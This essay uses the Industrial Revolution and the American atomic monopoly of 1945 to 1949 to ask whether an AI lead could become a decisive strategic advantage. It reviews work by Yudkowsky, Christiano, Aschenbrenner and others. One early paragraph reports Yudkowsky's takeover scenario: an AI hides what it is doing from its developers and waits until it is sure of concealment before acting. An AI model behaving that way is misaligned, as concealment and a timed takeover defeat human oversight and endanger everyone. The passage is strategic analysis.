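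*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that it is hard to draw a plausible growth curve on which AI shows up in world output well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply to the post objects that this pictures the wrong curve, and offers a simple model instead. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so that world output is human output *H* plus AI output *A*. Suppose also that *A* multiplies by *g* each year while *H* stays the same. The first one-year doubling begins when

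H + g·A = 2·(H + A), so A = H / (g − 2)

If AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1 percent as much as people, and total output has since risen 1.98-fold, just short of the four-year doubling the test requires. A little ordinary growth in human output would be enough to pass. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people, and total output has risen by only 12.5 percent by then. In this model, a slow takeoff therefore requires AI output to grow no more than about threefold a year. The test doesn't depend on who owns the machines, so one company could dominate even a takeoff that passes it.

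In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of an exchange between them, Yudkowsky doubts that economic output would give any warning. He expects world growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone almost at once. He points out that people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting it approved and made. Similarly, an AI that could drive a car would still need permission to use the roads. He also expects no small, visible takeover before the real one, because an AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would expect its developers to catch it and would wait, while an AI sure of hiding everything would act.

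British growth was modest in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, which gives Yudkowsky some support, since output was a late sign of change then too. But anyone who counted factories or steam engines could have seen that something was happening. The equivalent today might be spending on data centers. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This figure measures what companies spent on AI, not the work AI did for them, so it doesn't count against Yudkowsky's forecast.

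### How far ahead Britain got

The table gives shares of world manufacturing, in percent, from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a page from a history textbook.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
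| Europe as a whole | 23.2 | 28.1 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Britain's share rose twelvefold in 130 years and then began to fall. A table on Fordham University's website shows a larger lead and a steeper decline. In it, Britain's share of world industrial output fell from 31.8 percent in 1870 to 14 percent in 1913, when the United States had 35.8 percent. The table probably leaves out most handicrafts, which still employed huge numbers of people in Asia. Britain's share was higher still on an even narrower measure, at 40 to 45 percent of the world's modern industrial capacity in 1860, when it had about 2 percent of the world's population.

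Britain's share of total world output was much smaller. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), writes that Britain's share of world GDP increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Maddison's estimates show a rise that large only when starting in 1500, long before the first factories, when Britain's share was about 1.1 percent. It was 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870, so it roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870.

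Davidson uses the eightfold figure to suggest that the United States, which has about a quarter of world output, could reach about 70 percent by leading in AI. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since multiplying the American share itself would give twice the world's output. The same method gives the United States about 52 percent using Britain's rise since 1700, and about 38 percent using its rise since 1820. The British precedent therefore does not clearly support a forecast of more than half of world output.

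In 1870 Britain also had higher output per person than the United States and every other European economy, and only Australia was richer, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). By 1913 the United States had passed Britain.

How long other countries took to catch up with Britain depends on the starting year. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives an index of industrial output per person by the Swiss historian Paul Bairoch, but warns that the data are "far from perfect". The next table uses his index to estimate when other countries reached Britain's level in a given year. Most of the dates are approximate because they fall between the years he covers.

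| British level of | Belgium reached it | United States reached it | Germany reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 1854 | 1865 | 1880 |
| 1860 | 1903 | 1897 | 1905 |
| 1880 | 1913 | 1904 | after 1913 |

Belgium reached Britain's 1830 level of industrialization 24 years later, but took 43 years to match Britain's 1860 level, because British industry grew fast in between. A country can steadily copy the leader and still fall further behind. From the 1880s the gaps narrowed, and the United States overtook Britain around 1910.

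### Trying to keep the machines at home

Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its technology. As Jeremy (1977) recounts in *Damming the Flood*, Parliament passed its first restriction on exporting textile technology in 1695 and kept adding more. In the 1780s it extended the bans to metalworking tools and to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 it penalized people who recruited British coal miners to work abroad.

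Foreign governments had been recruiting skilled British workers for decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who had sided with the exiled Stuart kings. He collected samples of English tools and products for the French government and persuaded skilled workers to move to France. About a thousand British artisans went there during the eighteenth century. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States after memorizing the design of its spinning machines. A water-powered mill was running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

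The bans were hard to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned blog post based on Jeremy's article, describes smugglers who loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. A consul in Philadelphia was one of the few officials abroad who reliably identified offenders, and he once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them. Emigrants could also lie. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools, wrote home in 1817 that American customs officers had asked whether he swore a false oath to get away. He answered with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is responsible for it, and the officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

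Jeremy found that the policy also became increasingly contradictory. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but did not lift the ban on exporting machinery until 1843. For nineteen years, a mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine there that he could not legally export from Britain. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban sacrificed machine makers, who wanted to sell abroad, to machine users, who wanted to keep good equipment from foreign competitors.

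This is good evidence that a whole country has trouble keeping industrial methods secret. It is weaker evidence about a single AI company, which has fewer people to watch, and Kokotajlo draws that distinction himself. Leaks alone also did not let other countries catch up with Britain. Americans had Slater's machines by 1790, but American industry took until about 1865 to produce as much per person as British industry had in 1830. Countries that copied British designs still needed mechanics and cheap power, and in the early 1820s Britain mined almost fifteen times as much coal as the German states.

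Britain's decades of advantage came from the gap between discovery and large-scale use, not from its laws. A leader in AI could have a similar advantage if rivals knew its methods but lacked the chips and electricity to use them at the same scale.

### The countries left behind

Economic historians call the widening gap between industrial countries and the rest the Great Divergence, a name that Kenneth Pomeranz made famous in a 2000 book. Much of Asia declined in absolute as well as relative terms. In Bairoch's figures, industrial output per person fell by more than 60 percent in China between 1750 and 1913 and by about 70 percent in India, partly because cheap factory cloth ruined hand spinners and weavers.

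Industrial weapons made conquest easier. During the First Opium War, which began in 1839, British steamships could move up Chinese rivers against wind and current. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about fifty of its own. Kokotajlo argues that any one of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

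Countries that lagged behind the industrial leaders could still be very hard to conquer. Ethiopia, which had bought modern rifles from Europeans, destroyed an Italian army in 1896. A few years later, Britain needed hundreds of thousands of troops to defeat two small Boer republics in southern Africa. Japan had only 2.4 percent of world manufacturing in 1900, but it kept its independence and defeated Russia in 1905.

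The powers near the industrial frontier checked each other, often quickly. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, which wooden fleets could not have fought on equal terms, and Britain launched a larger one the next year. But this did not protect the rest of the world. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, the powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Rivalry probably sped up the conquest, because each government feared that another would take whatever it left alone. People who expect several AI powers to restrain one another should therefore ask how those powers would treat everyone else.

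Colonial rule also had causes other than industry. The East India Company, a private company, gained control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765, before there were any cotton factories, with an army of mostly Indian soldiers and help from Indian bankers and nobles. It went on to govern most of India until the British government took over in 1858. A modest military advantage was enough when the company could turn local rivals into allies. The company's rise may be the closest historical parallel to a company gaining political power through technology, although it took a century and had state support.

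The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence. It mostly excludes AI that can do everything people do, so its evidence concerns a less extreme transition than the one Hanson and Christiano discuss. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, while companies in China, the second-largest recipient, attracted $9 billion. In a dataset covering only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity, the United States had about 74 percent of the capacity in May 2025. Even if its true global share is much lower, it could easily exceed Britain's 40 to 45 percent of modern industrial capacity in 1860.

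The countries' models were much closer in capability. The Council quotes a Microsoft report from November 2025 that put Israel, the last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200, only 11 months behind the American frontier. Use was also spread widely across all but the poorest countries. The United States accounted for just 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic. In 2024, middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent.

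The Council suggests that developing countries might skip a stage, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without building landlines. AI services do travel more easily than steam engines, but a country where many people use AI may still own very little of what produces it. Indians in the nineteenth century could also buy the products of British factories, and these purchases helped destroy Indian manufacturing.

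The best reply to the colonial comparison is that today's weaker states are stronger than most of the states that Europeans conquered. China and India, the biggest losers of the first divergence, have nuclear weapons, and China trains some of the best AI models. Almost every country has an army with modern guns. A second divergence could leave many countries poor and dependent without leading to another age of conquest.

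### First to invent, or first to use widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the United States pulled ahead as Britain declined because it spread general-purpose technologies, which have uses in many industries, more widely through its economy. He thinks other countries rise the same way. In a Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he rejects the usual explanation that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

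His first example is a process for making wrought iron that Henry Cort developed in Britain in the 1780s. It made iron cheap, but iron goods were a small part of British exports and didn't earn large monopoly profits. The process mattered to growth mainly after about 1815, once British firms used the iron to build precise machines for many other industries.

His second example is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and made very sophisticated machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. But American manufacturers used such tools in far more industries, to make interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this mostly to engineers. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded colleges that taught practical subjects. Within a few decades, by his count, the number of American universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred, and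 many of them trained engineers. Britain trained too few engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory and connected them poorly to industry.

Ding concluded in 2022 that the United States and China were both too concerned with being first to make breakthroughs in AI, and that they would do better to train many competent engineers and help ordinary firms adopt what the leaders had already built. If AI follows the earlier pattern, its effect on national productivity may take about four decades to appear. Such a delay would support the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, because rivals would have time to respond before a lead in invention turned into power.

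The size of the United States explains some of what Ding attributes to adoption. By 1900 the United States had overtaken Britain in total manufacturing, with 23.6 percent of the world's output against 18.5 percent, but its manufacturing output per person was only 69 percent of Britain's. It took the lead in total output largely because it had almost twice as many people, along with abundant coal, ore and farmland. Ding's explanation better fits the next decade, when American output per person also passed Britain's.

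Ding's theory also concerns economic strength over decades, which is different from a decisive strategic advantage. A state might use AI to break into its rivals' computers or design weapons long before its clothing firms and hospitals learn to use it well. In the nineteenth century, a shortage of engineers limited adoption, and new ones took years to train. If AI systems can do that engineering themselves, the bottleneck Ding identified would disappear early.

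The adoption figures the Council reports do not establish how fast this is happening. About 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4 percent two years earlier. But on another measure, 45 percent of companies paid for some AI subscription, up from 7 percent in January 2023. Many companies evidently buy the tools well before they change how they work, as Ding would expect.

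### Whether people and organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit the transformation more than the technology will. Their position builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species.

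Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators might change their procedures, rather than treating the delay as a reason to dismiss AI. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who want to preserve existing institutions.

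Kapoor and colleagues apply the same caution to AI that automates AI research. AI systems have improved rapidly at tasks whose results a computer can check, but they see a growing gap between performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out whole research projects, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they put more weight on helping society withstand misuse than on restricting who has the technology.

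Yudkowsky agrees that institutions slow things down, but only until there is "an AI over the threshold to bypass bureaucracy". This reply assumes the kind of AI whose arrival is in dispute. A reply that assumes less is that some of the most important uses of AI need very little cooperation from outsiders. A company can use AI in its own research without asking a regulator, and an army can adopt it faster than a hospital. A large and sudden lead could therefore emerge in a few places even if the economy as a whole takes a long time to adopt AI.

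The Industrial Revolution also shows how a new technology can remove a bottleneck. *Explosive growth from substitution* draws on a 2025 paper by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who estimated what limited British growth over several centuries. Before industry, an economy needed land to grow food, firewood and fodder for horses. Population, wages and the stock of capital all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarce and raised rents sharply. But rents stayed nearly flat, so production must have become much less dependent on land. The obvious explanation is that coal and steam replaced wood and muscle.

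For AI, the scarce input would be human labor. Growth could speed up enormously if AI came to make up most of the economy and its whole supply chain, from chip factories to power stations, needed very few workers. So far labor's share of income has not fallen much, and according to the essay, nobody seems to have seriously estimated how much labor the AI supply chain uses. Such an estimate would be a good test of Kapoor and colleagues' view. As long as the supply chain needs many people, their habits and organizations will limit how fast it can grow.

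Slow institutions may offer little protection, however, if other countries have faster ones. In 1876 a British firm opened China's first railway, a short line near Shanghai. Chinese officials bought it the next year and tore it up. They had controlled the pace of change in their own country, but in 1895 China lost a war to Japan, which had been building railways since 1870.

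## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949

On July 16, 1945, the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. The Soviet Union first tested one on August 29, 1949. For the four years and six weeks in between, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Even so, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

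Some writers on AI conclude that the United States had a decisive strategic advantage and chose not to use it. Others think it never had one, because its bombs were too few and too hard to deliver. Which view is right depends partly on numbers that hardly anyone knew at the time.

### How many bombs there were

Senator Brien McMahon was the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control. In a 1949 speech, he asked whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said that only the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, senior officers and a few others knew the answer.

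The government has since released the figures. The table compares the official count, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, with a widely copied series from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

| Year | Official count | Official total yield (kilotons of TNT) | NRDC, end of year |
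|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

NRDC's series is almost certainly the official one shifted by six months, so the official count is the one to use. Every NRDC figure from 1945 to 1959 is exactly halfway between the official figures for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. The official 1946 count of nine bombs was for June, so the official figures probably show the middle of each year from then on. The United States had a little under 200 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first.

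The official count overstates the early arsenal, because a "weapon" could be a set of parts in storage. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission warned President Truman that the supply was inadequate. There were probably enough parts for about seven bombs, and none was assembled.

The shortage of bombs was partly a choice. A third bomb would have been ready to drop on August 19, 1945, ten days after Nagasaki, according to a military memo described in Airminded's *The third atomic bomb* (2009). At one bomb every ten days, the United States would have had about thirty by the next summer, instead of the nine it actually had. But after Japan surrendered, many scientists went home, and the reactors that made plutonium developed serious faults.

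Uranium was also scarce. *Memorandum by the Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Lilienthal's account of a White House meeting in April 1947, records Truman asking whether the supply of raw materials had improved. The answer began with imports from Belgium, which ruled the Congo and its uranium mines. The arsenal grew quickly only after tests in the spring of 1948 showed that more efficient designs worked. The United States built 4 weapons in the official year 1947, 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949.

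### Getting them to a target

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 10,000 pounds, and only specially modified B-29s could carry one like it. According to Fandom's military history wiki, 65 of these aircraft had been built by the end of 1947. The website Weapons and Warfare says that the air force had 60 suitable bombers in late 1948, and that the main atomic unit, the 509th, would have needed five or six days to prepare, collect the bombs from an Atomic Energy Commission site and reach a base overseas.

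The 509th was one of the better units. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* reports that American air power shrank from 243 groups in March 1945 to 48, many of them unfit for combat. In a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, not one bomber completed the mission as planned, according to the commander, Curtis LeMay.

The B-29 and its successor, the B-50, could not reach Soviet targets from the continental United States, so the United States needed bases in allied countries, which would have had their own reasons to fear a war. The bombers were also too slow to avoid jet interceptors, according to Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36*, and Soviet air defenses improved as the American arsenal grew. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946, when its bombers would have faced few jets. By 1949 it had far more bombs, but the Soviet MiG-15 was entering service.

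### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

In late 1948 the secretary of defense asked for an estimate of what the planned bombing would do to the Soviet Union. Six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, worked on it under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), is the best evidence on whether the monopoly was decisive, because the officers had access to the plans and assumed that everything went right, with every bomb reaching its target.

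The plan, called Trojan, was for a war started by the Soviet Union. American bombers would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs, and then continue with atomic and ordinary bombs. According to historians, the opening attack would have used 133 atomic bombs, most of the 1949 stockpile.

The committee expected the opening attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and injure millions more. It would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently, and severely damage oil refining. The committee did not expect the attack by itself to make the Soviet government surrender or to seriously weaken its control. It predicted that the bombing would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight, because it would seem to confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers.

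The committee also thought that the bombing would not stop the Soviet army at first. The army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired", though it would weaken later as fuel and equipment ran short. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but its army could punish the United States by overrunning the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

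The Second World War supports this part of the estimate. Germany occupied much of the western Soviet Union, and about 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war, ten times Harmon's figure, but the country did not surrender. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, accepted the report in general but warned that nobody could predict morale with confidence.

Harmon and colleagues nonetheless called the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly, and expected its early use to save many Allied lives. They thought it would help the United States win, but that the war would still require armies, ships and perhaps years of further fighting. On this assessment, the bomb fell far short of giving the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

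### Diplomacy under the monopoly

The United States tried to turn its lead into lasting control of atomic weapons through an international agreement. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written for the State Department in 1946, proposed that an international body own the uranium, the stockpiles and the dangerous plants. The body would spread the plants among countries so that none had too many. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but other countries would see this as a sign of war and have time to respond.

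Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under his terms, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union called this a trick to preserve the monopoly and wanted a ban on atomic weapons to come first. It had already begun its own crash program to build a bomb in August 1945.

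An agreement to share control is hard to reach once one side is ahead, and here each side had a reason to reject the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its work on the bomb while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them.

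The monopoly didn't prevent challenges in Europe either. Communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union cut the road and rail routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, where they made headlines, but they could not carry atomic bombs. American and British planes supplied the city by air until the blockade ended on May 12, 1949. Soviet forces did not shoot the planes down, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb. The monopoly may therefore have limited how far Stalin would go, but it did not let the United States dictate terms.

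### How the Soviet Union caught up

Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the device the Soviets tested in 1949 was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program a year or two. Fuchs also passed on production figures for bomb material, so Soviet leaders may have had a better idea of the size of the American arsenal than most US senators did.

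Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor and separate the plutonium. The reactor that supplied its first bomb did not start until June 1948. Uranium that Soviet teams found in defeated Germany probably saved another year. The bombing of Hiroshima had also revealed the most useful secret, that an atomic bomb would work.

American officials disagreed about how long the lead would last. In April 1945, the secretary of war and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told Truman that the Russians might have a bomb within four years. That was almost exactly right, but Groves later talked of twenty years. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

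The United States learned of the Soviet test from a weather plane flying near Kamchatka on September 3. Its filters had caught radioactive particles, and a laboratory in California measured how far the different elements had decayed. They had all formed at the same moment, as in an explosion, and the laboratory correctly dated the test to August 29.

### Whether the advantage was there to press

In his 2018 post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano argued that the bomb may be the best example of rapid change after a technology crosses a threshold. The bomb took about four years to build and, by his estimate, another four to become substantially better than ordinary explosives. He guessed that a four-year lead was decisive but a two-year lead would not have been. He thought the United States could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb but did not push its advantage.

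Part of his case is a grim comparison of costs. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. If the two bombs dropped on Japan killed 100,000 people each, that works out at $10,000 per death, about what he thought firebombing cost. Later bombs cost about $25 million each to make. A stockpile of 100, with the development cost included, would cost $4.5 billion and could kill ten million people, or $450 per death:

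($2 billion + 100 × $25 million) / (100 × 100,000) = $450

By 1950, then, atomic bombing was more than ten times cheaper than firebombing. His inputs are rough. The death toll is near the high end of the estimates, but the firebombing figure of £5,000 was worth about $20,000 at the time, and these two errors roughly cancel. More importantly, the calculation assumes undefended cities. Both atomic attacks in history were on a country with almost no air defense left.

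One commenter on Christiano's post objected that armies don't plan by cost per ton of explosive, and suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target. On that measure the change was enormous, since about 280 bombers burned much of Tokyo in March 1945 and only one was needed to destroy Hiroshima. Another commenter thought a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or codebreaking would also have decided the Second World War. If so, the atomic lead was not unusually valuable for its length.

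The two readings are easier to judge if we ask whether the United States lacked the means to dominate, the knowledge that it could, or the will to try.

For most of the period, the United States lacked the means to defeat the Soviet Union. With 9 or 13 bombs, it could have destroyed only several cities. A defender of Christiano's view replied that these numbers reflect the decision to demobilize. On this argument, if the war had continued in 1945, the United States would have kept making bombs, and its air force was still huge. A dozen successful attacks on capitals and production centers might then have forced a surrender. The point about production is fair, but Harmon's committee did not expect a surrender even after attacks on 70 cities.

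The American arsenal grew quickly after 1949. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 weapons, perhaps ten times as many as the Soviet Union, which had few ways to reach American cities. If the United States ever came close to a decisive advantage, it was probably in those years, after its monopoly had ended. A state can therefore have a monopoly on a weapon and still be unable to win with it, and its advantage can keep growing after a rival gets the weapon.

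The Americans also did not know how much time they had or where most of the Soviet atomic plants were. Even inside the government, secrecy separated planners from the people who knew about the bombs. American intelligence officers had to predict how far Soviet armies would advance in a war, but they were not told when, where or how heavily the Allies would use atomic weapons.

To keep a monopoly, the United States would have had to find every later program. It might have failed, since in 1968 the CIA still said Israel might start a weapons program within several years, when Israel had already built a bomb. Christiano's defender replied that inspectors could have gone anywhere if no country could refuse them, but this assumes the United States already had the power that the inspections were meant to protect.

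Some people were willing to use the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favored an early attack on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell mostly wanted to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons. Truman never adopted the idea. A first strike that killed millions would have horrified much of the American public, and the allies who provided the bases would have faced the Soviet army.

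Later history suggests that willingness to attack mattered separately from the ability to do so. The United States seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, when it had more than 20,000 weapons and China had none, but let China test a bomb in 1964. Christiano is therefore right that leaders may leave a large advantage unused. One of his commenters concluded that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the holder's values. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes a related distinction between being almost certain to get one's way and being able to do so with negligible losses. The United States never had an advantage large enough to keep its losses negligible, and that may be the only kind a democracy would readily use.

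On balance, the critics are right about the years of the monopoly itself. The United States might have won a long war, but much of Western Europe would have been lost in the process, and there was no guarantee that the United States could govern what it had won.

### Two kinds of sudden change

Comparisons between AI and the bomb often confuse two events, which *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) separates. One is the jump in explosive power. In 1940, no explosive was even twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best was about 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times. The 1945 figure matches the Nagasaki bomb, which weighed about 4.6 tons and exploded with the force of 21,000 tons of TNT.

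The other event is the chain reaction in a pile of uranium. Once the pile reaches a critical mass, the reaction runs far faster than the pile's builders could act. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to this second event. His comparison is not about how much more powerful one generation of technology is than the last.

Grace attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to physics, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones and nothing in between was available. Christiano agrees, and adds that nobody can make a cheap, feeble atomic bomb first and improve it gradually. Grace thinks the chain reaction explains very little of the jump, since ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions. Scientists discovered fission only in 1938, so even if weapons had improved evenly over the next seven years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years' worth of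 progress at the old rate.

AI has no obvious equivalent of that gap, because a slightly worse AI system is usually possible and often useful. The bomb shows that a technology can jump a long way at once, but it is weak evidence that AI will. Someone who expects a jump in AI has to point to a cause in AI itself, such as a critical level of research ability, and can use the bomb only as an illustration.

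### The bomb in AI strategy

Aschenbrenner's essay series Situational Awareness (2024) uses both events as analogies. He expects AI that does AI research to set off rapid self-improvement, like an atomic pile going critical. The resulting superintelligence would invent weapons that outclass existing ones, like the jump in explosive power. A lead of a year or two could be militarily decisive, and in a very rapid takeoff a few months could be enough. He compares the result to the start of the atomic era and writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

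The United States had no such dominance between 1945 and 1949. Aschenbrenner's argument better fits another of his examples, the Gulf War of 1991, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition left its government in power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence too, by locating submarines, sending tiny drones to sabotage missiles and building far better missile defenses. A leader in AI would have to do this against today's nuclear powers, whereas the United States could not dictate terms even in 1945, when no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

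Situational Awareness also says that the United States used its nuclear lead to build the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, by offering other countries help with peaceful uses, and it recommends the same course for AI. But the American attempt during the monopoly, the Baruch Plan, failed. The Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when five countries had tested a bomb, and the Soviet Union helped to negotiate it. American power contributed to the system, but so did an agreement between rivals who could destroy each other.

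Groves had given a simpler version of Aschenbrenner's advice before the first test. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), he wrote that if the United States kept its lead, its future would be "much safer" and the chances of world peace greatly improved. The country had more nuclear weapons than any other for many years, but it still had to live with the risk of a nuclear attack.

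*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses the atomic comparison to argue against a race to superintelligence. A race makes sense only if superintelligence is a sudden leap that defeats existing deterrents, more like the bomb than the Industrial Revolution. But rivals who believe this have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system able to beat the world's armies would also be disastrous for the country that built it, and whoever controlled the system could overturn that country's democracy.

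Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather that nobody raced and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. If states do face a trust dilemma, reliable inspection would be enough to stop the race. But they might still disagree about who should give up what first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Baruch Plan. An AI agreement would avoid the worst of this problem if states reached it before anyone had superintelligence.

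The monopoly is poor evidence about whether a rival would attack preemptively. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project through its spies, but it was an American ally fighting Germany and had no way to bomb the project's plants in Tennessee. In later cases, the United States did not attack China's nuclear program, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance, by hacking its data centers or, at the extreme, striking them with missiles. They think this threat could keep the peace, as the threat of nuclear retaliation has, and call the arrangement "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It resembles the nuclear balance that followed the American monopoly, except that it is meant to stop anyone from getting a monopoly.

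Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with the lower level could defeat others in most conflicts, for example by crippling their infrastructure with cyberattacks, but could not remove their nuclear weapons. A state with the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", could also remove those weapons. By this standard, the American monopoly on the bomb was not a strategic monopoly, because the Soviet Union could have fought on without nuclear weapons.

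Delaney doubts that the threat of sabotage would work as reliably as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is obvious, but no single step in AI development clearly warrants an attack, since the leader could add computers and run larger training jobs gradually. The rival might also prefer to copy the leader or steal its system. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then use sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent. These numbers are guesses, but the proposal depends on several doubtful steps all going as planned.

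### How long other leads lasted

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* compares the bomb with other strategic technologies. In Katja Grace's summary, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The table gives dates for the best-known races.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
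| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | less than a month |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | a few months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 5 years |

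Some of the gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 used a less powerful design, and the Soviet Union first tested a design like the American one in November 1955, three years after the United States. The first American in space made a short suborbital flight, and no American orbited the Earth until February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

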